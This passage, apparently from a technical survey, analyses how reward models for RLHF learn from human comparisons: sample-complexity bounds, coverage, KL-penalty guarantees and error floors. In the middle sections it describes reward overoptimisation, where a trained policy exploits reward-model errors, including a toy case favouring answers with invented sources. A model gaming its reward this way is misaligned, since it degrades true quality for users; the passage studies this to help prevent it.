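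Shah and colleagues measure how well the comparison graph is connected by the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair appears. A small value means the graph has a bottleneck. With d items and n comparisons, the total squared error over all items is of order d²/n for the best graphs. These include the complete graph, where people compare every pair equally often, and the star, where they compare every item with one central item. In a chain, where they compare each item only with its neighbours, the error lies between order d³/n and d⁴/n, because the learner has to add up many estimated gaps to compare the two ends, and the errors accumulate.

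Suppose 32 chatbots are nearly equal in quality and a developer wants a typical error of 0.1 in each score. According to the large-sample formula, this takes about 6,000 comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, 11,600 in a star and 66,000 in a chain. The chain's disadvantage grows with the number of items.

In a "barbell", people compare all pairs within each of two groups, but only one pair across them. This is about as bad as a chain. With two groups of 16 chatbots, if each of these pairs is compared equally often, only one comparison in 241 gives information about the gap between the groups.

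The complete graph also takes many comparisons, since covering each pair of 32 items once requires 496. For small budgets, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a sparse graph in which each item is compared with only a few others but no group of items is poorly connected to the rest. In their simulations, ranking the graphs by error gave much the same order as the theory predicts.

Raters of language models almost always compare answers to the same prompt. If every answer had a separate score to be learned, the comparison graph would split into thousands of unconnected pieces, and a label on one prompt would give no information about the others. Scoring answers by shared features lets labels on one prompt inform scores on another. In Zhu and colleagues' theorem, the matrix Σ of feature differences takes the place of the graph's Laplacian. If a feature rarely differs within a pair, its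 weight is hard to estimate, much as a bottleneck in the graph makes the scores on either side hard to compare.

### Full rankings and split pairs

Developers often ask raters to rank K answers. Rankings are usually modelled with Plackett–Luce, in which the rater first picks one answer as the best, choosing each with probability proportional to e^r, where r is that answer's reward. The rater then picks from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. With two answers, this reduces to Bradley–Terry. To train InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated them as separate comparisons.

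Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimated reward function converges at the same rate in d and n whether each ranking is split into pairs or used whole. Their bound for the full ranking has an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, which they attribute to a loose analysis. In large samples, using the full ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance, because splitting ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

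Splitting a ranking of K answers into pairs increases the variance of the estimates by an amount that depends on the rewards. When the answers have nearly equal rewards, the increase is 6% for K = 4 and 14% for K = 9. Counting the pairs as independent labels is a bigger mistake, because under the same conditions a ranking of nine answers splits into 36 pairs but contains about as much information as 12 separate comparisons.

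Raters can also pick just the best of several answers. Shah and colleagues show that this changes the constants but not the rate.

### Neural reward models

Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change during training and no fixed d describes the problem. Theorists then need another measure of how many different reward functions the network can represent.

A covering number generalises the count of rules in the finite-class bound. It is the smallest number of reward functions such that every function in the class is within a chosen distance of one of them. The earlier count of 2^65,536 rules for LLaMA 7B has a natural logarithm of about 45,400, but many of those rules make almost identical predictions. With R = 6, at most 121^4,096 functions are enough to match every reward difference to within 0.1. The logarithm of that number is about 19,600, so the bound requires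 fewer comparisons, though still a large number.

Rademacher complexity, which came up earlier with graded labels, does not require such a count. For each random assignment of signs to the n pairs, we find the function in the class whose reward differences correlate best with the signs. The complexity is the average of that correlation over many random assignments. A class that can match any pattern of signs has a high complexity.

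Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this measure to bound the error of a reward model without assuming that rewards are linear. Their theorem allows some comparisons to count more than others. With equal weights, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(θ̂) − L(θ°) ≤ 4·Rad_n(F) + C_l·√(2·ln(2/δ)/n).

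L is the expected logarithmic loss on new comparisons from the same source, θ° is the best model in the class, Rad_n(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the class's reward differences, and C_l is the largest possible loss. The benchmark is θ° because, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, the true human reward is generally not in the class.

For linear rewards of bounded size, the complexity is at most R/√n, regardless of d. With δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an excess loss of at most 0.1 nats then takes about 19,000 labels at R = 2 and 162,000 at R = 6. This is an 8.5-fold increase, compared with 1,800-fold for the estimation theorem. The exponential growth disappears because the bound concerns predictions of labels, and a lopsided choice is easy to predict even if the size of the gap is unknown. But 0.1 nats is a weak guarantee, because for two answers whose rewards differ by 1, knowing the true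 rewards improves on guessing by only 0.11 nats.

The bound is usually useless for large networks. A network with billions of weights can fit almost any pattern of labels on its training pairs. If it can do so with reward differences of ±6, its Rademacher complexity is 6 and the bound on the excess loss is above 24 nats. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of only 0.69 nats. Bounds based on the size of the weights avoid this problem in principle, but many of them multiply the norms of the layers, so 32 layers with a norm of 2 together contribute a factor of about four billion.

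Both calculations cover every function the network could represent. Training reaches far fewer of them, since it starts from a pre-trained model and often passes over the labels only once. PAC-Bayes bounds can account for the starting point.

### Measured learning curves

If the theoretical rates held exactly in practice, quadrupling the number of labels would halve the excess loss under the Rademacher bound and quarter it under the linear theory. The loss on new comparisons from the same source would approach that of the best model in the class.

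*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts ranged from 2 to 1,000. A scaling law with a "square-root-logarithmic" form fitted the results well across model sizes and levels of label noise. However, the labels came from a fixed reward model with 70 billion parameters, which is more consistent than people are.

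In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained on human judgements at a much larger scale. They used 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. Their models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters.

On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy rose with more data and larger models, but the curve depended heavily on answer length. When voters had preferred the longer answer, accuracy was 82% very early and improved little after that. When they had preferred the shorter one, it started at 57% and improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The model had first learned that longer is better, and most of the remaining labels went toward learning the exceptions. Logarithmic growth adds about the same number of points with each doubling of the data, whereas under a 1/√n law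 the gains would shrink, because each doubling would close 29% of the remaining gap to the model's best achievable accuracy.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested the models on comparisons from other sources, with mixed results:

- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data for every model size.
- On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest improved on none.
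- On tests of people's or GPT-4's general preferences, the loss soon stopped falling or even rose.

The theorems apply only when new comparisons come from the same source as the training data, so the last result does not contradict them. StackExchange voters may want different things than chatbot users do. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that they do, and that the difference is partly about style, since their models came to favour shorter answers as training went on. With an adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more data still did not help.

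### More labels or better labels

The source of the labels can matter as much as their number. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums before choosing StackExchange. The model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, when trained on StackExchange data, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, even though the test also covers chat and safety.

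Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared checked and unchecked labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons from public datasets did not improve on their initial reward model. When human annotators and language models filtered or corrected the labels, performance kept rising as the data grew. A model with 8 billion parameters needed only about 290,000 of the checked comparisons to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

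Random mistakes alone would hardly explain the flat curve. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, a comparison between close answers would carry a quarter of the information of a clean one, so 12 million pairs would still carry as much information as about 3 million clean pairs. Either the unchecked labels shared systematic errors, or they mostly repeated what the model had already learned. Some were certainly wrong, because the model improved further when pairs that had failed the checks were added to the training data with their labels reversed.

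A smaller experiment by Liu, Zeng and colleagues shows where better labels can come from. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions. The starting model averaged 71.0 across benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
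| Also search engines, language models and a way to run code | 74.2 |

Models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much less likely to be. Annotators still gave one verdict per pair, so the improvement came from better-informed judgements. In the U → H → Y chain, the tools raised cognitive capacity without changing the feedback format.

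Some systems need few labels because the model already has most of the relevant knowledge. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge model that compares answers using a written list of criteria. Its performance rose markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The model that writes the criteria scored 85.6 with 1,000 samples and 86.0 with 12,000. The paper attributes this to explicit criteria making the judge's task easier. Neither model is a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, so these numbers do not apply to one.

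Training a reward model on more human labels can even lower its test score. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had over 6,400 annotators compare answers to about 40,000 prompts, with three to five people on each. They then trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on all of the data and on parts of it. On RM-Bench, a test that includes long but wrong answers, the model trained on everything scored 78.5%, compared with 79.9% for the one trained on the English and code samples and 82.4% for the one trained on the roughly 8,000 multilingual samples.

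Length again explains much of the difference. When the wrong answer was as concise as the right one, the English and multilingual models both chose correctly about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, accuracy dropped to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual model. On JudgeBench, a test of factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the English model scored 73.7% and the multilingual model 69.4%.

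These experiments vary the raters, the prompts or the test along with the number of labels, so they do not isolate the exponent for human feedback. Reward models' benchmark scores also do not reliably predict how well the finished assistant performs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used each reward model to train the same chatbot, which initially scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. It reached 87.0 with the English reward model but only 69.8 with the multilingual one, even though the multilingual model had scored higher on RM-Bench.

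## From an accurate reward model to good behaviour

Developers train a reward model on answers from one policy, then use it to train a policy that produces different ones. The estimation theorem bounds the error on the kinds of pairs that people compared. But training pushes the policy towards answers with the highest estimated reward, which raters may almost never have seen.

### A policy that fails however many labels it has

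Zhu and colleagues prove their negative result, the loss of at least 0.1 that more labels do not cure, with a single prompt and four answers. To make their example concrete, suppose that the first feature records whether an answer cites an invented source, with a true weight of −1, and the second records whether it has headings, with a true weight of 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every answer and only makes the weights add up to zero.)

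| Answer | Invented source | Headings | True reward | Estimated reward after one unlucky label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | yes | no | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. Under Bradley–Terry, the rater in the comparison with C picks B, with its invented source, about 27% of the time. If the rater picks B, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, about 1.36, because no other label affects the estimate of that weight. The greedy policy, which always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward, then chooses A and loses 1.0 in true reward compared with D.

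Further comparisons of A and B improve only the estimate of the weight on headings. As n grows, the expected loss therefore settles near 0.27. (The written proof, which covers n above 500, uses a cruder estimate and gets 0.13.)

The reward model looks very accurate on the labelled pairs, even though it misjudges the gap between B and C by 2.36. At n = 10,000, that pair is only one comparison in 10,000, so on its own it produces a typical error of only 0.024.

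Ackermann and colleagues describe such failures as distribution shift, meaning that the data the model receives in use differ from its training data. They cite earlier work for this view, including *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025). Regret is the reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy.

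Low error guarantees low regret when every possible answer is common enough in the labelled data. If the average absolute error on that data is 0.01 and each answer has a probability of at least p, the greedy policy's regret is at most 0.01/p. For a fixed set of possible answers, a small enough error therefore guarantees a good policy. A language model has so many possible answers that p is close to zero, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

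### Pessimism and coverage

A learner that accounted for the uncertainty in its estimates could have avoided answer A. Zhu and colleagues build such a learner from their estimation theorem, using an approach called pessimism. The theorem gives a confidence set, a region around the estimated weights that contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner scores each policy by the lowest reward it would get under any weights in this set, then picks the policy with the highest score.

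Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so the learner values every answer relative to a reference, which is C in this example. If the confidence set contains the true weights, the pessimistic value of A cannot exceed its true value of −0.9. The value of D depends only on the weight for headings, which n − 1 comparisons have measured, so its pessimistic value is 0.1 minus a margin that shrinks as 1/√n. The learner chooses D once that margin is below 0.1. Before then it may choose C, whose true value is only 0.1 lower than D's.

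The general proof splits the regret into three parts:

1. the true value of the best policy minus its pessimistic value;
2. the pessimistic value of the best policy minus that of the chosen policy;
3. the pessimistic value of the chosen policy minus its true value.

The second part is at most zero because the learner chose the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The third is at most zero because a pessimistic value never exceeds the true one. The regret is therefore no larger than the gap between the best policy's true value and its pessimistic value, so poor data about bad answers does not weaken the bound.

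Zhu and colleagues turn this into the following guarantee, for data in which the compared answers differ in every relevant direction:

regret ≤ C·Λ·√((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

The square root is the same as in the estimation theorem, and C is again a fixed constant. The new factor Λ is the coverage coefficient. It is the distance between the average features of the best policy's answers and the reference features, with each direction divided by its typical difference within the labelled pairs.

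Suppose the best policy differs from the reference by one unit in one feature, and only one labelled pair in 100 differs in that feature, also by one unit. Then Λ is 10, and the same guarantee requires 100 times as many labels as it would if every pair differed in that feature. In the example with four answers, Λ is about 1 for the best answer, D. For A and B the corresponding number is about √n, which cancels the benefit of more labels.

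Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for large enough n, no method can guarantee a regret below the order of Λ√(d/n). The upper bound still holds if any other policy replaces the best one on both sides of the inequality, so a pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any policy that the labels cover.

Computing a confidence set for a large neural network is impractical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF plays a similar role, because it keeps the policy near answers like those in the data. But the penalty is less precise, because it discourages moving towards well-studied answers as much as towards unknown ones. If the reference policy gives the four answers equal probability, its average true reward is −0.45. Training on the unlucky estimates with a penalty of strength β = 1 puts 80% of the probability on A and B and lowers the average to −0.74. This is better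 than the greedy policy's −0.9 but worse than not training.

### How far the reward error can shift

The KL penalty does give a guarantee when extreme errors are rare enough. Let Z be the reward model's error on an answer, the estimated reward minus the true one, and let π_ref be the reference policy. The error is σ-sub-Gaussian under π_ref if, for every number λ,

ln E_ref[e^(λ(Z − E_ref Z))] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

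Large errors are then at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

To see how much the average error can change in training, consider the policy Q that multiplies each answer's probability under π_ref by e^(λZ) and rescales. For any trained policy π, KL(π‖Q) cannot be negative. Writing it out gives

λ(E_π Z − E_ref Z) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[e^(λ(Z − E_ref Z))] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + λ²σ²/2.

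Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2KL)/σ makes the right side as small as possible:

E_π Z − E_ref Z ≤ σ√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)).

With σ = 0.5, a policy 0.5 nats from the reference can have an average error at most 0.5 higher than the reference's. At 8 nats, the limit is 2.0. Applying the same argument to −Z limits how far the average error can fall.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies this inequality to the reward itself. If rewards are σ-sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, no training algorithm can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2KL). A larger gain is possible only if rewards have fatter tails under the reference policy. Mroueh also shows that errors in the learned reward reduce the improvement in the true reward. The bound on Z implies that the true gain is at least the measured gain minus σ√(2KL), where σ now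 describes the error.

The bound also applies to best-of-N sampling, in which the system draws N answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions on the reward, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats. This limit is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and reaches 8 nats at about N = 8,100.

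If the errors follow a normal distribution, a policy that maximises the error alone reaches the limit exactly. A policy trained on the estimated reward instead maximises the sum of true reward and error. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. At 8 nats, the average true reward has risen by 3.6 and the average error by 0.9. The true reward in this example keeps rising however far training goes, although the estimated reward rises by more. The true reward can fall only if high scores come increasingly from error, for example because errors have fatter tails than true rewards or grow in regions without labels.

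The standard deviation of the errors on a test set is not a safe value for σ. Suppose the error is zero except on one answer in a million, where it is 10. The standard deviation is only 0.01, which would give a limit of about 0.05 at 13.8 nats. But a policy that always gives the overrated answer is 13.8 nats from the reference, and its average error is 10. σ must therefore be at least 1.9 to satisfy the definition. A test set of a few thousand answers would probably show no errors.

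The assumption about tails is unnecessary if probability ratios are limited. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) assumes that, for some fixed number ρ, no policy under consideration makes any answer more than ρ times as likely as the reference does. The mean squared error under the new policy is then at most ρ times its value under the reference, so the typical error grows by a factor of at most √ρ. In the one-in-a-million case, ρ is a million and the bound gives 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is correct.

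For best-of-N sampling, ρ is at most N. For KL-regularised training with estimated rewards between −B and B, Cho and Sun show that ρ is at most e^(2B/β). With B = 1, this bound is about 7.4 at β = 1. At β = 0.05, a value that Ackermann and colleagues use in their experiments, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the KL penalty alone gives no useful guarantee.

### Faster rates with a KL penalty

Besides limiting how far errors can shift, the penalty makes the trained policy less sensitive to small errors. A tiny change in an estimate can make a greedy policy switch to a different answer, whereas a KL-regularised policy changes its probabilities gradually.

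Let π* be the policy that maximises average true reward minus β·KL(π‖π_ref). On this objective, the loss of any policy π is exactly β·KL(π‖π*). When π comes from a reward model whose errors are small compared with β, this is approximately

Var(Z) / (2β),

where the variance is over answers drawn from π*. With β = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the loss is about 0.02. Halving the errors reduces it to 0.005. Since squared estimation error falls as 1/n, the loss also falls as 1/n, rather than as 1/√n.

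*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves matching rates in a setting where the learner observes noisy rewards directly, then extends the upper bound to comparisons. Let N(ε) be the covering number of the class of reward functions. When ε is small enough, a loss of ε takes at least on the order of

ln N(ε) / (βε)

samples. Without the penalty, the usual requirement is of order 1/ε². The two expressions are equal at ε = β, leaving out the factors that depend on the reward class, so β marks roughly where the faster rate begins to matter. For a target looser than β, the ordinary 1/ε² is the smaller number. With β = 0.1, tightening the target from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 10 times as many samples at the fast rate and 100 times as many at the slow one.

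The fast rate also requires good coverage. The upper bound in *Sharp Analysis* is of order

max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) · ln N,

where D measures how well the reference policy covers the answers that matter. With β = 0.1 and D = 10, the first term is 10,000 and dominates until ε falls to 0.001. Until then, a tighter target costs almost nothing extra, but the initial outlay is large. The method that achieves this bound samples in two stages, so it relies on collecting new labels during training.

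The objective in these results penalises distance from the reference policy, so a policy with zero regularised loss may still have less than the maximum reward. If the best answer has probability p under the reference, the reward of π* can be up to β·ln(1/p) below that answer's reward. For β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 1.4. Lowering β reduces the shortfall but raises the number of labels needed for the fast rate.

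### Reward overoptimisation in experiments

Reward overoptimisation occurs when the estimated reward keeps rising during training while the true reward stagnates or falls. Measuring it with people would require fresh judgements throughout training. Mroueh and Ackermann et al. describe experiments in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, and later scored the resulting policies. The smaller model's score rose roughly with √KL, as the shift bound would allow. The gold score rose at first and then fell, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N sampling.

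The shift bound suggests that if label noise were the only source of error, four times as many labels would halve σ, and the policy could then move four times as far in KL before the limit on the error reached the same value. Error also arises when no model in the class matches the true human reward. Ackermann and colleagues show that in this case, even with unlimited labels, training finds the model that fits best on the original policy's answers, and a different model may fit best on a later policy's answers.

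They propose to correct the reward model by reweighting the old labels. Let π₁ be the policy that wrote the labelled answers, and π the current one. A pair of answers a and b gets the weight

π(a | s)·π(b | s) / (π₁(a | s)·π₁(b | s)).

Reweighting the loss gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate. The weights do not depend on the raters, because a rater's choice between two given answers does not depend on which policy generated them. On average, the reweighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy, so the method needs no new labels.

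The drawback of weighting is greater variance. If no weight exceeds W, the bound on the reward model's excess loss is W times as large as without weights. Matching the unweighted bound takes about W² times as many labels if Rademacher complexity falls as 1/√n.

Weights for text quickly become very large. If the current policy makes each of an answer's 50 tokens (words or word fragments) 10% more likely, the whole answer becomes 117 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of almost 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their main language experiments. This reduces the weight of 14,000 to 1.01 and removes nearly all of the correction.

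The method alternates between retraining the reward model and training the policy. After each round, it also resets part of the training algorithm and measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. The table compares three rounds of this method with ordinary RLHF. The percentages show how often the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Three rounds with reweighting |
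|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average of three runs, and each of the others is from a single run. In a test where the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and verdicts instead of the gold model, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

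The improvement is large for summaries, but reweighting may not be the main cause. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's gain. The weights are nearly equal, so they probably don't explain the rest. Weakening the original penalty did not match the full method, so the choice of reference seems to matter as well as the penalty's strength.

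Ackermann and colleagues also varied the number of labels, with one run per setting. Their method got gradually worse with fewer labels but stayed ahead of ordinary RLHF. Direct preference optimisation did better than methods that train a reward model and then sample new answers when there were few labels, but worse when there were more. This fits the idea that a policy can safely move further when its reward model has seen more data, though the experiment does not measure σ or test the predicted relationship with KL.

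A toy problem with two-dimensional actions shows the benefit of reweighting more clearly, because Ackermann and colleagues could use the full weights. The first reward model was accurate near the initial policy but became inaccurate as the policy moved away from it, so the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible one in three rounds.

### Labels for whole trajectories

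An AI agent takes many steps to book a trip or repair a program, but people often judge only the result. The sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory. When a label covers a whole trajectory, the learner has to infer which steps contributed to the result.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a fixed dataset of n trajectories with H steps each. Every step earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the goal is to maximise the total. Each trajectory has one noisy label, between 0 and H, whose average equals the total reward. Their algorithm, another pessimistic method, guarantees a regret of order

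H²·√(ρ/n),

up to logarithmic factors, if the policy and reward classes are rich enough. Here ρ limits how much more often the best policy visits any situation and action at a given step than the data do. They also prove that no algorithm can beat H²/√n in general, even when ρ is at most 2.

A chain of independent decisions shows how such a rate can arise. Suppose each step offers two actions whose average rewards differ by δ, and the label is always either 0 or H. Changing one action moves the average label by δ, while the label's standard deviation is about H/2, so detecting the better action takes on the order of (H/δ)² trajectories. With δ around H/√n, the learner cannot reliably find the better actions, so it gets a constant fraction of the H steps wrong and loses on the order of H·δ, or H²/√n. If the label were instead the sum of independent scores for the steps, its standard deviation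 would be at most √H/2 and the same argument would give only H^1.5/√n, so precise scores for whole trajectories can recover part of the loss.

For a regret of ε, the general bound gives on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. Ren and Xie compare this with an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for data with a reward at every step. In this comparison, labelling only the outcome of 20-step tasks takes about 20 times as many trajectories as labelling every step. The total number of labels is of the same order, because labelling every step takes 20 labels per trajectory. Step labels therefore mainly reduce the number of trajectories, which matters most when running the agent is expensive.

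Comparing two trajectories gives the same dependence on H, ρ and n, apart from constants that depend on the choice model. Those constants may be large because total rewards can differ by up to H. If raters respond to the total reward, as Bradley–Terry assumes, they can choose the same one of two long trajectories almost every time.

Coverage also means something different when people compare whole trajectories. Zhu and colleagues' version of the estimation theorem for this case uses differences between the trajectories' total features instead of differences between single answers. If an agent in the data always runs the tests exactly once for each file it edits, the totals for the two actions never vary separately. A learner can then estimate from the labels the combined value of editing and testing, but not the value of either alone.

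The problem becomes much harder when a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds. Suppose each of H steps has two options, one right and one wrong, and the data come from an agent that picks at random. Each right option appears in half of the trajectories, so coverage at every step is good. But only one trajectory in 2^H succeeds, and the rest are all labelled zero. Ren and Xie prove that reducing expected regret below 1/8 can take at least 2^(H−2) trajectories, which is about 262,000 for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40. Feedback on individual steps would remove this difficulty, as in the earlier example of the critic who named the first wrong step.

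A competent starting policy avoids the worst of this problem. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without error in 36% of attempts, so successes are common in its data. Ren and Xie also identify ways of combining step rewards for which the number of trajectories needed grows only polynomially with H. These methods require the final label to preserve enough information about the rewards at individual steps.

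## Errors that more labels cannot remove

Under the bounds so far, a developer who collects enough of the right labels can make the error as small as they like, provided that the model class contains the true reward. *The Alignment Bottleneck* instead proves that there is an error floor, a positive risk that no learner can get below. The formula for this floor contains the capacity C of human feedback but not the number of labels n.

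### Deriving the floor

Suppose an assistant can add ten optional features to its answers, such as headings, examples and sources, and each user either wants or does not want each one. There are then M = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible targets, each with one answer that suits it perfectly. In general, the theorem needs a list of M targets and M answers in which

- answer i has a loss of at most ε if target i is the true one, and
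- answer i has a loss of at least ε + Δ if any other target is the true one.

Losses lie between 0 and 1. Under 0–1 loss, an answer with exactly the right features has loss 0 and any other answer has loss 1, so ε = 0 and Δ = 1.

The target is equally likely to be any of the M targets, independently of the prompt. A person with this target gives feedback, and the learner sees the prompt and the feedback before choosing an answer. The proof has three steps.

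1. Treat the answer as a guess about the target. The paper assumes a rule for reading a guess off any answer, such that a wrong guess always means a loss of at least ε + Δ. In the example, the rule just notes which features the answer has. If q is the probability of a wrong guess, the risk is at least (ε + Δ)·q.
2. Find the least uncertainty that can remain. The target has an entropy of log M before the feedback, and the feedback carries at most C about it, so at least log M − C remains.
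3. Find the most uncertainty that can remain. To learn the target from the guess, we first need to know whether the guess is right, which takes at most log 2. Only if it is wrong do we also need to know which other target is the true one, which takes less than log M. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most log 2 + q·log M. This is Fano's inequality.

Steps 2 and 3 together give q ≥ 1 − (C + log 2)/log M, and step 1 turns this into

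risk ≥ (ε + Δ)·(1 − (C + log 2)/log M).

With 1,024 targets, log M is 10 bits. If the feedback carries 1 bit, the 0–1 loss is at least 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

For a single click, the true minimum error is much higher than 0.8. Two buttons can lead to only two different answers, so the learner is right at most 2 times in 1,024. Getting near 0.8 requires a signal with more possible values that still carries only 1 bit, such as a form with 1,024 options on which the person ticks the right one about 16% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. The best possible error is then about 0.84.

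Solving the inequality for C gives the capacity that a target risk r requires:

C ≥ (1 − r/(ε + Δ))·log M − log 2.

With ten features, the learner needs at least 8 bits of information from feedback to be wrong at most 10% of the time. With 20 features, it needs at least 17 bits.

### One target for each item, or one for all

*The Alignment Bottleneck* concludes that more samples alone cannot lower the risk. Whether that follows depends on what the samples are about.

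In the paper's model, each item has its own target, drawn at random and independently of the others. The learner receives feedback on an item and then answers that same item. An assistant that asks each new user one yes-or-no question before answering would fit this model. Replies from a million earlier users do not help it work out what the next user wants, because in the theorem all 1,024 targets are equally likely. The floor of 0.8 therefore holds for every n.

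An assistant trained with RLHF, by contrast, has to respond to each prompt before it gets any feedback on that prompt. If every user's wishes were independent of everyone else's and of the prompt, the assistant could only guess, and would be wrong 1,023 times in 1,024. RLHF is useful because people share many of their wishes, so raters' labels help predict what later users will want.

When all the labels concern a single target, their information adds up. If people form each judgement afresh, so that the labels are independent once the target is fixed, n labels carry up to n times C. The floor becomes

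(ε + Δ)·(1 − (nC + log 2)/log M).

At 1 bit per label, the lower bound on the error falls by 0.1 with each label and reaches zero at the ninth. The learner is still wrong half the time at that point, because nine perfect answers leave two possible targets. A tenth answer identifies the target.

When raters make random mistakes, more labels keep reducing the error but never bring it to zero. As in the earlier test between two reward differences, the KL divergences of independent labels add up. Chen and colleagues show that, with two equally likely candidates and a total divergence of at most β nats, every method has an error probability of at least ¼e^(−β). A label from a rater who is right 73% of the time adds 0.46 nats, so the minimum error is 16% with one label and 0.25% with ten. A majority vote with ties broken at random has a higher error, which falls from 27% with one label to about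 6.5% with ten.

The floor returns if the labels all come from one compressed judgement. Suppose a developer writes rating guidelines once, and thousands of raters follow them exactly. The guidelines then take the place of H in the U → H → Y chain, so the labels can't reveal anything about the target that the guidelines don't contain. If the guidelines contain 4 bits about the target, the floor can never drop below 1 − 5/10 = 0.5, because more labels only help the learner reconstruct the guidelines.

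The table gives the floor for 1,024 targets under 0–1 loss when each label carries at most 1 bit.

| Number of labels | New target for every item | One target, fresh judgement each time | One target, one 4-bit judgement repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 9 or more | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Real labelling projects probably fall between the last two columns, since raters judge each pair afresh but share instructions, training and often a culture. Labels from more raters in the same pool then add less information than the same number of independent labels would.

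### How large the floor is

The figure of 0.8 also depends on the loss. Under 0–1 loss, an answer with nine of the ten features right counts as a complete failure. If the loss averages over many small decisions instead, the floor can be tiny.

Suppose the learner must rank k answers, and its loss is the share of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Two of the k! possible rankings may differ in only one pair, so the margin Δ is 1 divided by the number of pairs, as *The Alignment Bottleneck* points out. For ten answers, log M is 21.8 bits and Δ is 1/45, so feedback that carries 1 bit gives a floor of 0.020. Without any feedback the floor is only 0.021, although a random ranking gets half the pairs wrong on average. For 100 answers, the floor cannot exceed about 0.0002.

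Choosing a shorter list of rankings that differ in more pairs raises the margin but lowers log M. The paper therefore defines its "information wall" as the highest floor that any permitted list gives.

Rate–distortion theory handles average losses better. The rate–distortion function R(D) is the least information about the target that a signal must carry to allow an average loss of D. If the feedback carries at most C, the average loss cannot be lower than the D at which R(D) = C. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) uses this argument for one of several lower bounds it proposes.

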